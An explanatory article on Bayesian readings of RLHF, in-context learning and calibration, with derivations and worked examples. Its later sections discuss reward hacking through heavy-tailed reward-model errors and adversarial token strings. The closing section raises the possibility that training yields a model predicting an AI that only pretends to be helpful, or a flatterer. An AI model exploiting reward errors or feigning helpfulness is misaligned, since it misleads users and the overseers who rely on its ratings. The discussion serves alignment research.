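# Bayes' rule as an account of RLHF, in-context learning and calibration in language models

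## Bayes' rule, language models and four meanings of "Bayesian"

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of new evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English cleric whose essay on the subject was published in 1763, after his death. Language models are AI systems that learn to predict text. Since at least 2021, researchers have used Bayes' rule to interpret how training on human feedback changes these models, how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In this research, "Bayesian" can describe the goal of training, the trained model's predictions, the computation inside the model, or the probabilities it states in words. Readers can easily mistake a proof about one of these for a finding about another.

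### Bayes' rule

Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. The rule is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis holds. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. The divisor P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, and dividing by it makes the posteriors of all the competing hypotheses add up to 1.

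The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) works through an example with mortality figures. Let H be the hypothesis that a randomly chosen American who was alive on January 1, 2000 died during that year. About 2.4 million of 275 million did, so the prior is 0.00873. The evidence is that the person was 75 or older, which was true of 57% of those who died and 6.04% of the whole population. The posterior is therefore 0.57 × 0.00873 / 0.0604, or about 0.082.

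The same update is often easier in odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. About 5.6% of those who survived the year were 75 or older, so the ratio is 0.57 / 0.056, roughly 10. Prior odds of 0.0088 become posterior odds of 0.089, which again correspond to a probability of 0.082. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

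People often use Bayes' rule to make forecasts. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, with equal prior probability, and the first toss lands heads. The posterior probability that the coin is biased is 0.4 / 0.65, or about 0.615. The probability of heads on the next toss is the average over the two hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities: 0.615 × 0.8 + 0.385 × 0.5, or about 0.68. Statisticians call this kind of forecast the posterior predictive distribution.

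### Language models, log loss and KL divergence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sequence, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

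Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, its internal numerical parameters, to minimise the log loss on a very large body of text. At each position in the text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

This loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose that in some context the next token is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. The average loss is 0.69 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and 0.76 if it gives 0.9.

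The extra 0.15 that the overconfident model pays is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

With P = (0.7, 0.3) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), the sum is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) = 0.15. Swapping P and Q gives 0.12, so the order matters, and the difference can be much larger. If the target distribution is 70% "yes" and 30% "no", and a trained model only ever produces "yes", the reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's outputs, is 0.36. The forward KL, which averages over the target's outputs, is infinite, because the model gives "no" zero probability. Training that minimises reverse KL can therefore produce a model that never gives one of the target's answers, since the penalty for omitting it is finite.

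All these probabilities are for strings of text, not states of the world. *"It will probably rain"* and *"Rain is likely"* are different strings, and the model splits its probability between them. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) draws this distinction for scientific uses. If a doctor gives a model the same patient record twice, once with the evidence first and once with the question first, the same verbal answers may get different probabilities. Getting a probability for a state of the world requires a rule that maps phrases onto states.

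### Training on human feedback

A language model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with a question about the capital of Germany. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one part of it.

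RLHF starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations to answer questions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the usual link between scores and choices. In it, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. Under this model, if the scores differ by 1, people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early and widely copied version of RLHF, developers collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

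In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Chasing the score alone would be a mistake. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy would then put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty and maximise

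average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a model whose divergence from its starting point is 10 must gain one unit of reward to offset the penalty.

RLHF no longer dominates post-training as it did when ChatGPT came out. Lambert describes current recipes that have many rounds and include both RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. So a theorem about the KL-penalised objective covers one stage of a modern model's training, and possibly a small one.

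### In-context learning, calibration and coherence

In in-context learning, a language model gets better at a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give an example in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives its highest probability to "Polish". The prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities, and "a physicist" would also be true of Curie. The two examples make it more probable that the task is to name nationalities, which invites a comparison with Bayes' rule.

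A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to claims match how often those claims are true. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 70% should be true.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it satisfies the axioms of probability and its members are consistent with one another. Coherent probabilities need not match what actually happens.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) illustrates incoherence with a bet. An agent assigns probability 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative. If it treats these probabilities as fair prices for contracts that each pay 1 if their outcome occurs, it will buy both contracts for 1.10. Exactly one will pay out, so the agent loses 0.10 whichever outcome occurs. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

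Filbry and colleagues call calibration an "external and orthogonal criterion", and simple examples show that a forecaster can be coherent without being calibrated, or calibrated without being coherent. A forecaster in a desert who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of none every morning is coherent but badly calibrated, since it rarely rains there. A forecaster who gives incoherent pairs of probabilities can still be calibrated across a large pool of questions, if the claims it rates too high offset those it rates too low. Following Bayes' rule does not guarantee calibration either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes subjective Bayesians, who permit any coherent prior. Two agents can update flawlessly on the same evidence and still end up far apart because their priors differed greatly.

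### Four claims

Someone who calls a language model Bayesian may be claiming that the distribution that would score best on its **training objective** is a posterior. Korbak and colleagues prove this for reward training with a KL penalty, where the optimum is the starting model's distribution reweighted towards high-reward texts. The starting model acts as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Such a claim needs a mathematical proof. Experiments cannot refute the proof, but they can show that real training runs break its assumptions. The hypotheses are whole texts, so this posterior describes which replies a model should produce, not whether those replies are true.

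A claim about **predictions** is that the trained model's output probabilities match a posterior predictive distribution. Here the hypotheses are usually latent concepts, the unobserved sources or tasks that might have generated a document. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits its pretraining distribution exactly. If that distribution is a mixture of many sources, the match follows. Researchers can test whether actual networks come close most cleanly on artificial tasks where they can calculate the right answer. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built such tasks in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. Small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, reproduced the exact posterior to within 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ bits, while simpler networks of the same capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger. For a released model, nobody can write down the correct posterior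 over everything in its training data, so researchers look for signs of a mismatch, such as a forecast that shifts when they reorder examples whose order should carry no information.

The claim about **internal computation** is that the network represents a posterior and uses it to produce its answer. Outputs alone cannot establish this. Researchers train probes, small models that read a quantity off the network's activations, and overwrite the activations to see whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the posterior. Both methods require access to the weights, which limits most outside work to small networks and models with published weights.

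The final claim is that a model's **stated probabilities**, the numbers it gives when asked, update by Bayes' rule. Anyone who can query a released model can test this by asking for a prior, the likelihoods and a posterior, then comparing that posterior with the one the prior and likelihoods imply. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) makes this comparison for people and for two language models, and both models gave posteriors below those that their own priors and likelihoods implied. However, Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning, but do drastically better once they can reason at length and run code.

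### Why none of the four implies the rest

A proof about the training objective shows which distribution is optimal, but training may not reach it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish defining a target distribution from approximating it, and the network may be unable to express the target at all. The designers of *Scientist AI*, a proposal from the nonprofit LawZero, seem to accept that training may fall short. The Bayesian posterior is the unique minimiser of their training objective, but according to *Latent Coherence* (2026), they expect the system's direct predictions to be "potentially incoherent" and add a step of averaging over possible explanations, partly to correct this.

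Correct predictions don't show how a model produces them. In the coin example, a table with the entries 0.65, 0.68 and 0.72, for a run of no heads, one head and two heads, gives exactly the Bayesian forecasts, but nothing in it represents the probability that the coin is biased. Large networks receive inputs too varied for a plain table to cover, which is a reason to doubt that they work this way everywhere, but it doesn't show what they do instead.

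Conversely, a system can hold a correct posterior, report it correctly and still not act on it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) proves this with two toy systems. Their task is either to copy a bit or to flip it, and one informative example reveals which. Both systems store the same posterior and give identical answers to every question about probabilities. One uses the stored posterior to do the task, but the other always copies, so it fails whenever the rule is to flip. Wu grants that the second system is an implausible model of a competent reasoner, but ruling it out requires evidence about how the system uses its posterior, which no number of matching reports can provide.

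Something close to it occurs in real models. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied a task with five rounds. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences over price, duration, stops and departure time stay fixed, but the assistant never sees them directly. An ideal assistant would keep a posterior over the possible preferences. The main tests compared two fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2 9B, an open-weight Google model. One was trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations, the other on the users' true choices.

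On new cases, the copy trained on the ideal assistant agreed with it 84% of the time and the copy trained on true choices 69% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Probes could read a posterior over the user's preferences out of both copies, though less accurately from the second. The researchers then injected a preference into the activations and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and only then. The copy trained on the ideal assistant scored 0.77 on this test, and the copy trained on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance. The second copy apparently carried information about the user that its recommendations did not fully use. A further check supports this, since feeding the copy's decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's formula raised agreement by nine percentage points, compared with two for the other copy.

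Even in the better copy, the posterior remained readable in upper layers where injecting a new one had no effect, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on probes alone. The experiment also has weaknesses. Tsvilodub and colleagues count the copy trained on true choices as passing their tests of behaviour and representation because it responds to reordered and noisy evidence in the right pattern. But it disagrees with the ideal assistant in three cases out of ten, so it might not pass under a stricter standard. The interventions also had no effect until they covered dozens of tokens and eight layers at once.

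The probabilities a model states can be right for reasons that have little to do with the network's own predictions. If a model writes a short program to calculate a posterior, as Filbry and colleagues allowed, the number it reports will be consistent with Bayes' rule because the program applies the rule. The model's next-token probabilities on another prompt may still depend on the order of the examples.

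Logically independent properties can still be correlated, and in capable models the correlation may be strong. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared a model's answer to one direct request for a probability with a belief inferred from all of the model's responses together. For the best models, the single answer captured over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. For weak models it captured much less, and the inferred belief was less closely connected to what those models did.

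## Proof that reward training with a KL penalty has a posterior as its optimum

When developers train a language model for reward and penalize it for moving away from its starting distribution, a single distribution achieves the highest score, and its formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The proof takes a few lines, and nobody seriously disputes it. Researchers disagree about what it means, including whether a reward is evidence in any ordinary sense and whether developers should want the optimum at all.

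### The derivation

Write x for a complete text, π₀(x) for its probability under the starting model, π(x) for its probability under the model in training, and r(x) for its reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call π a policy. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

Korbak and colleagues compare π with the tilted distribution, which reweights the starting model by the exponential of the reward:

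π*(x) = π₀(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two distributions:

r(x) = β log( π*(x) / π₀(x) ) + β log Z

Now put this expression in place of r(x) in the objective. The two terms in log π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π*(x) ) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

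Z depends on the starting model, the reward and β, but not on π, so training cannot change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The highest possible value of J is therefore β log Z, and only π* reaches it. For a model that answers prompts, the same steps apply to each prompt separately, with its own Z.

In terms of Bayes' rule, π₀ is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, Z is the overall probability of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. The divergence in the last line is a reverse KL, so a network that cannot match π* exactly may minimize it by leaving out some of the texts that π* includes.

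### An example with three replies

Suppose a model has three possible replies to a prompt.

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, the weights π₀ exp(r) are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Their sum, Z, is 2.15, so the best possible score is log 2.15, or 0.77. The starting model has no penalty and scores 0.5. A model that always gives reply C gets a reward of 2 but has a penalty of log 10, or 2.3, so it scores −0.3, which is worse than the starting model. The optimal model has an average reward of 1.065 and a penalty of 0.297, so it scores 0.77.

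The odds form of Bayes' rule shows what β does. The prior odds of C against A are 1 to 6. At β = 1, the difference in reward between C and A gives a likelihood ratio of e², or 7.4, and posterior odds of 1.23. Halving β squares the ratio to 54.6 and raises the odds to 9.1, as if the same evidence had been counted twice. As β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 1. As β grows, the probabilities return to their prior values. A reply with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

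### How a reward becomes evidence

The idea is older than its use on language models. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gathers earlier work from control theory into a framework called control as inference. To turn a decision into an inference problem, Levine adds a yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means that an action is optimal, and stipulates that

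P(O = 1 | x) = exp( r(x) )

Conditioning on O = 1 then produces a posterior over actions. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward may be above zero. Levine points out that any reward with an upper limit can be made to meet this condition, because subtracting the maximum from every reward leaves the posterior unchanged.

In the example, subtracting 2 makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0, so the probabilities of O = 1 become 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If we draw 1,000 replies from the starting model and accept each one with its probability of O = 1, we keep about 81 of the 600 As, 110 of the 300 Bs and all 100 Cs. The accepted replies are 28% A, 38% B and 34% C, which is both the posterior given O = 1 and the optimum at β = 1.

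In Levine's basic version, every action is equally likely beforehand, and the resulting objective is average reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices. Korbak (2024) explains in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* that replacing this uniform prior with a pretrained language model produces the KL penalty.

Sometimes exp(r) is a probability. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the tilted distribution is then the Bayesian posterior obtained by conditioning the starting model on its text being inoffensive. With β = 0.5, it is the starting model conditioned on the text passing two independent checks for offensiveness.

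The same algebra links reward training to variational inference. At β = 1, log Z is the log probability that a text drawn from the starting model is optimal. Korbak and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that J cannot exceed this number for any π, and the shortfall is the divergence KL(π ‖ π*). Statisticians call a quantity like J an evidence lower bound. They maximize it to approximate a posterior they cannot calculate directly, searching a family of manageable distributions for the closest member. In reward training, that family is the set of distributions the network can express.

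### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues think the chief benefit of this view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from finding a way to approximate it. Either step can fail on its own, since the target may misrepresent what people want or training may approximate it poorly. Exponentiating a reward is one way to choose the target. For a hard rule, such as never using a curse word, developers can instead set the probability of every text that breaks the rule to 0, then renormalise.

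Reinforcement learning is likewise only one way to approximate the posterior. IBM Research's *BRAIn* targets the same posterior but draws texts from another distribution, weights each text by its posterior probability divided by its probability of being drawn, and trains the model to imitate the weighted sample. With an adjustment to reduce noise, the method did significantly better than direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, on standard dialogue and summarisation tasks.

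*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) approximates the posterior without training the language model, so it can improve agents built on models whose weights are inaccessible. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel. At chosen steps, a small separate network predicts how much more reward each attempt will earn, and the program drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. If the predictions are right, the surviving sample approaches the posterior as the number of attempts grows. On shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method consistently beat prompting. With enough computation, it also beat reinforcement learning that had full access to a model's weights.

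Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from such alternatives, that the divergence must be what makes RLHF work and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for it. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins a model's fluency and variety, whereas a method that minimises a divergence without any reinforcement learning gets results comparable to RLHF. IBM's results suggest that the claim about the alternative method has held up, but the claim about removing the penalty looks weaker now. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a run in which developers trained OLMo-2 7B, an open model, with β = 0 and a program that checked its answers. The reward climbed over about a million attempts while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, which the lecture calls "a healthy shape". These curves don't measure variety, so the model may still have narrowed. But many runs now have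 no KL penalty, and with β = 0 the derivation gives no posterior.

### A posterior over texts

The hypotheses in π* are texts, so the posterior probability of a reply is how often the model should give it. In Bayesian inference about what people want, the hypotheses would instead be about their preferences. Suppose people value a short reply either one unit of reward more than a long one or one unit less, with equal prior probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one person choosing the short reply raises the probability that people value it more to 73%, and three people all choosing it raise that probability to 95%. The expected advantage of the short reply is 0.46 units after one choice and 0.91 after three. A Bayesian would therefore act on the preference cautiously at first and more firmly as the comparisons accumulated.

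Standard RLHF does not account for uncertainty about the reward scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers fit one reward model by maximum likelihood, picking the scores that make the observed choices most probable, and then treat those scores as the reward. The formula for π* contains the scores but not the number of comparisons used to fit them, so 100 comparisons and 100,000 comparisons would give the same posterior if they produced the same scores.

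A single reward also hides disagreement between people. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known RLHF projects in which annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. In the thesis, Korbak suggests that averaging over several views of what is worthwhile would be a more principled way to produce the training signal. That would bring RLHF closer to inference about preferences, but it is a proposal for future work and not part of the theorem.

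The same gap exists in reinforcement learning generally. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) defines reinforcement learning as learning to control an unknown system, so an agent has to infer what the system is like as well as choose what to do. The paper recasts a method called K-learning as a modification of control as inference that handles this statistical problem in a principled way, which exponentiating rewards alone does not do.

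### The weight of the evidence

A likelihood normally comes from a model of how the evidence arose. In the mortality example, it came from records that anyone could check. In reward training, developers instead stipulate the likelihood, setting the probability that a text with reward r is optimal proportional to exp(r/β), and they choose β. IBM Research describes exp(r) as the probability that an output is good "under certain assumptions".

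The Bradley–Terry model gives the stipulation some basis when β = 1. In it, exp(r₁ − r₂) is the odds that a person prefers text 1 to text 2, so the posterior odds of the two texts are their prior odds multiplied by the odds that a person would prefer the first. However, developers often set β much lower, and Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5. If 73% of people prefer one reply to another, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. At β = 0.1, these odds are raised to the tenth power, so a moderate preference becomes a likelihood ratio of about 22,000.

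That figure does not follow from Bayes' rule, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings. Early practice makes it even harder to interpret β as the strength of the evidence. According to RLHF Book, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models used a controller that adjusted β by up to 2% at each step to keep the divergence near a chosen target. The controller raised β when the model had moved too far and lowered it when the model had not moved far enough. This is like a scientist deciding in advance how much an experiment should change their beliefs, then weighting the data to produce that change.

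Korbak and colleagues say their account does not explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The tilted distribution produces this pattern if rewards under the starting model are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is σ, the optimum gains σ²/β in average reward at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. With σ = 1, the gain is 2 at a divergence of 2 and 4 at a divergence of 8. This match is suggestive but does not explain the result, because it compares the optima for different values of β, while Bai and colleagues measured progress during training.

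### Any model is a posterior for some reward

The derivation went from a reward to an optimal model, and one can also run it backwards. Rafailov and colleagues start from the rearranged formula

r(x) = β log( π*(x) / π₀(x) ) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, so β log Z cancels. The probability that a person prefers one reply to another can then be written using the trained and starting models alone, with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adjusts the language model until those probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. For each pair, the loss is

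−log σ( β log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

where σ is now the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The method needs no reinforcement learning.

Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, because such functions predict the same choices and have the same optimal model. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π₀) for some model π. So DPO can represent every class of rewards that the usual method can.

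The inversion is a problem for the Bayesian interpretation. Any model that gives positive probability to the same texts as the starting model is the exact posterior for the reward β log(π/π₀). In the example with three replies, if careless training had produced the probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, they would be the posterior at β = 1 for the rewards −1.8, −1.1 and 2.1. A model trained to insult its users would likewise be the posterior for a reward that favours insults.

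So the claim that a trained model is its starting model updated on evidence has no testable content until something outside the model fixes the reward. This can be a reward model that developers fitted beforehand and then froze, or a program that checks answers. In DPO, the recorded preferences and the chosen β must fix the reward. One can then ask how far a particular model is from π*, and it could be far.

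An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows how much the approximation method can matter. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Over 22 training runs, DPO achieved more reward than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, at every level of divergence, even when PPO received the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so PPO must have fallen short of it.

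### Errors in the reward

The posterior can be no better than the rewards it uses as evidence, and lowering β makes the model more confident in whatever the reward model got wrong. Suppose the reward model gives reply C a reward of 2 when its true reward is 0. With the correct reward, C would have a probability of 0.07 at β = 1 and 0.03 at β = 0.5. With the error, its probability is 0.34 at β = 1 and 0.66 at β = 0.5.

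The penalty is meant to limit this damage by keeping the model near texts that the reward model can score reliably. Its success depends on how extreme the errors can be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into true usefulness and error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. They prove that when the errors make the reward heavy-tailed and true usefulness is not, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the starting model that are no more useful than it.

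For example, suppose the probability of an error greater than t is 1/t², so an error above 1,000 occurs in one text in a million. A policy that produces such a text 1% of the time gains at least 10 units of average reward, and its divergence from the starting model is less than 0.1. A policy that produces an error above a million once in 100,000 texts gains just as much, with a divergence of less than 0.0002. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the first policy would have a divergence of about 9.9, and the penalty would discourage it.

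If the reward is heavy-tailed, there is no posterior for training to approach, because Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the starting model, is infinite at every β. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that Z is finite for real models, since a model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts and one of them must have the highest reward. But if the reward vastly overrates a few texts, the posterior may put nearly all its weight on them.

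The same problem can arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also study plain conditioning, which means keeping only texts whose reward exceeds a threshold, and they assume that error and usefulness are independent. As the threshold rises, average usefulness grows without limit if the errors have light enough tails, but falls back to its starting level if the tails are heavy. Bayes' rule explains the difference. An enormous score could come from an excellent text or an enormous error, and if enormous errors are much more common than excellent texts, the score is evidence of an error.

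Present reward models seem to produce light-tailed rewards, which is the safer case. Kwa and colleagues used small open reward models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores mostly looked close to a bell curve. They also searched for token strings that Starling 7B, one of those reward models, scores too highly. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. This evidence is limited because they tested only two reward models in depth, and because a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them.

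Even the reassuring theorems assume that error is independent of usefulness, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does with flawed rewards. If errors were heavy-tailed, the result with a fixed β would depend on the course of training. They think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still produce a useful model, but they expect the failure in many set-ups that rely on the penalty naively. If developers instead capped the divergence or adjusted β to hold it near a target, as the early controller did, they think the trained model would probably end up about as useful as the starting model. A bounded reward, such as a checking program's pass-or-fail score, rules out the heavy-tailed case, but a wrong answer that the program passes still gets the same boost as a right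 one.

### Whether the penalty is principled

Korbak and colleagues object to pure reward maximisation even when the reward is perfect, because they would not want the model to produce only the single best text. They say that keeping a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that combining many sampled answers often works better than taking the single most probable one.

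Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, agreed that choosing a target and approximating it are separate tasks, but not that the target should be spread out. He argued that the best action is not random, so in practice developers should often want a policy with zero entropy, which always gives the output that looks best given the model's beliefs. A user who wants ten different drafts needs variety, but he thought staying close to web text was an odd way to get it. Developers could reward variety directly, for instance by asking the model to solve the problem assuming its earlier attempts failed. On this view, the KL penalty is a useful hack that keeps the model exploring and slows its changes so that the reward model can keep up.

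Bayesian decision theory supports Christiano's position here. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a player who always guesses heads is right on 70% of tosses, while one who guesses heads at random 70% of the time is right on only 58%. A Bayesian assigns probabilities to the hypotheses and then picks the best action. A model that samples its replies from π* randomises its actions instead, and calling π* a posterior does not show that this is sensible.

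The replies to Christiano mostly concerned the quality of the feedback. Developers may never be able to reward a model for telling the truth rather than for saying what a rater believes. If so, staying close to existing text protects against optimising bad feedback too hard. Korbak develops this argument in the thesis, saying that we will never be certain we have the right reward function and that human text holds a great deal of information about what people value. A model that stays near that text is also more likely to reason in ways that people can follow.

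This is a good argument for having some prior, but not for the KL penalty in particular. Unless someone raises β by hand, π* gives an unreliable reward as much weight as a reliable one, and Kwa and colleagues show that a small divergence does not guarantee a small error. Experiments also suggest that the exact form of the restraint matters less than having one. In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of a longer work on predictive models, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss a study by Gao and colleagues that compared an explicit penalty with stopping training early. At the same divergence, the penalty led to a higher score from the flawed reward model but no higher true reward.

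The disagreement depends partly on what the model is for. A system that must choose one action has little reason to randomise, but a system meant to predict what people would write, or to convey how uncertain an answer is, needs a faithful distribution. Collapsing that distribution would destroy the information the system is meant to provide.

### Agents that act in an environment

The derivation assumes that the model determines the whole text. This is true when a model writes a reply, because each token it picks goes on the end of the text. An agent that searches the web or buys something also receives results it did not choose, and Levine shows that this changes the equivalence with Bayesian inference.

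Suppose an agent has two options that are equally likely under the prior, with β = 1. The safe option always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and −5 with probability 0.8, for an average of −3.4. Conditioning both the choice and its outcome on optimality gives the gamble a probability of about 60%, because its rare success has a very high exponentiated reward. In this posterior, the gamble succeeds more than 99% of the time, because conditioning changes the odds of success as well as the choice. If those odds are held fixed, the best policy under the same penalty gambles about 1% of the time.

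Levine describes this as assuming that the agent has some control over its environment, an assumption that makes the agent seek risk. To correct this, we hold the environment's probabilities fixed and change only the agent's choices. The identity J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*) still holds, but no policy can reach π*. The optimum is the distribution closest to the posterior among those the agent can bring about, so the inference is variational even with a perfect network.

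This matters for recent work that applies the Bayesian reading to agents. Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's responses as part of the policy and aim for the posterior over entire sequences of events, though they acknowledge that the tools an agent calls may respond unpredictably. Their method runs several attempts and keeps the good ones, so it can use successes that came from luck. An agent that makes a payment or sends an email usually has only one attempt, so it would be a mistake for it to imitate a posterior full of lucky outcomes.

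### RLHF as conditioning a predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the Bayesian reading to safety. It treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of the world that has access only to what reaches its training data. A prompt conditions this predictor on some text having appeared. Under the paper's "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", RLHF also conditions the predictor, but less directly, on the output having some property, such as being helpful. If the hypothesis is true, the model is still a predictor after RLHF, and developers can reason about its safety by asking what it is predicting. Otherwise, training may have produced something else, such as an agent with its own goals.

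The theorem supports the hypothesis that models trained in practice are best seen as conditioned predictors, but does not prove it. Korbak distinguishes this hypothesis from the weaker, proven claim that RLHF conditions the starting model in the limit. Hubinger and colleagues don't think the formal result holds when developers limit the divergence by stopping training early, though they suspect the practical difference is small. They also note that trained models often settle on a narrow range of outputs, which the limit does not predict.

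Even if the hypothesis is true, developers would not know which condition they had imposed. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model trained for helpfulness might come to predict the words of a very helpful AI or of an AI pretending to be helpful, and either would earn a high reward. Training on people's ratings of how beautiful images are could likewise produce a model that generates beautiful images, images that suit a particular rater's taste, or images that a flatterer would make to win that rater's approval.

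This ambiguity is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem gives a unique posterior over texts for every reward, while the ambiguity is about what kind of author produced them. Suppose the starting model gives a probability of 0.9 to a sincere author and 0.1 to a pretender, and that both write the same replies to every training prompt. The reward then has the same average for both, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds remain 9 to 1 however long the training lasts. Only prompts on which the two would behave differently can separate them, and those may be the prompts that developers cannot test. With an actual network, it is also uncertain how training on a small sample of texts will generalise to the rest.

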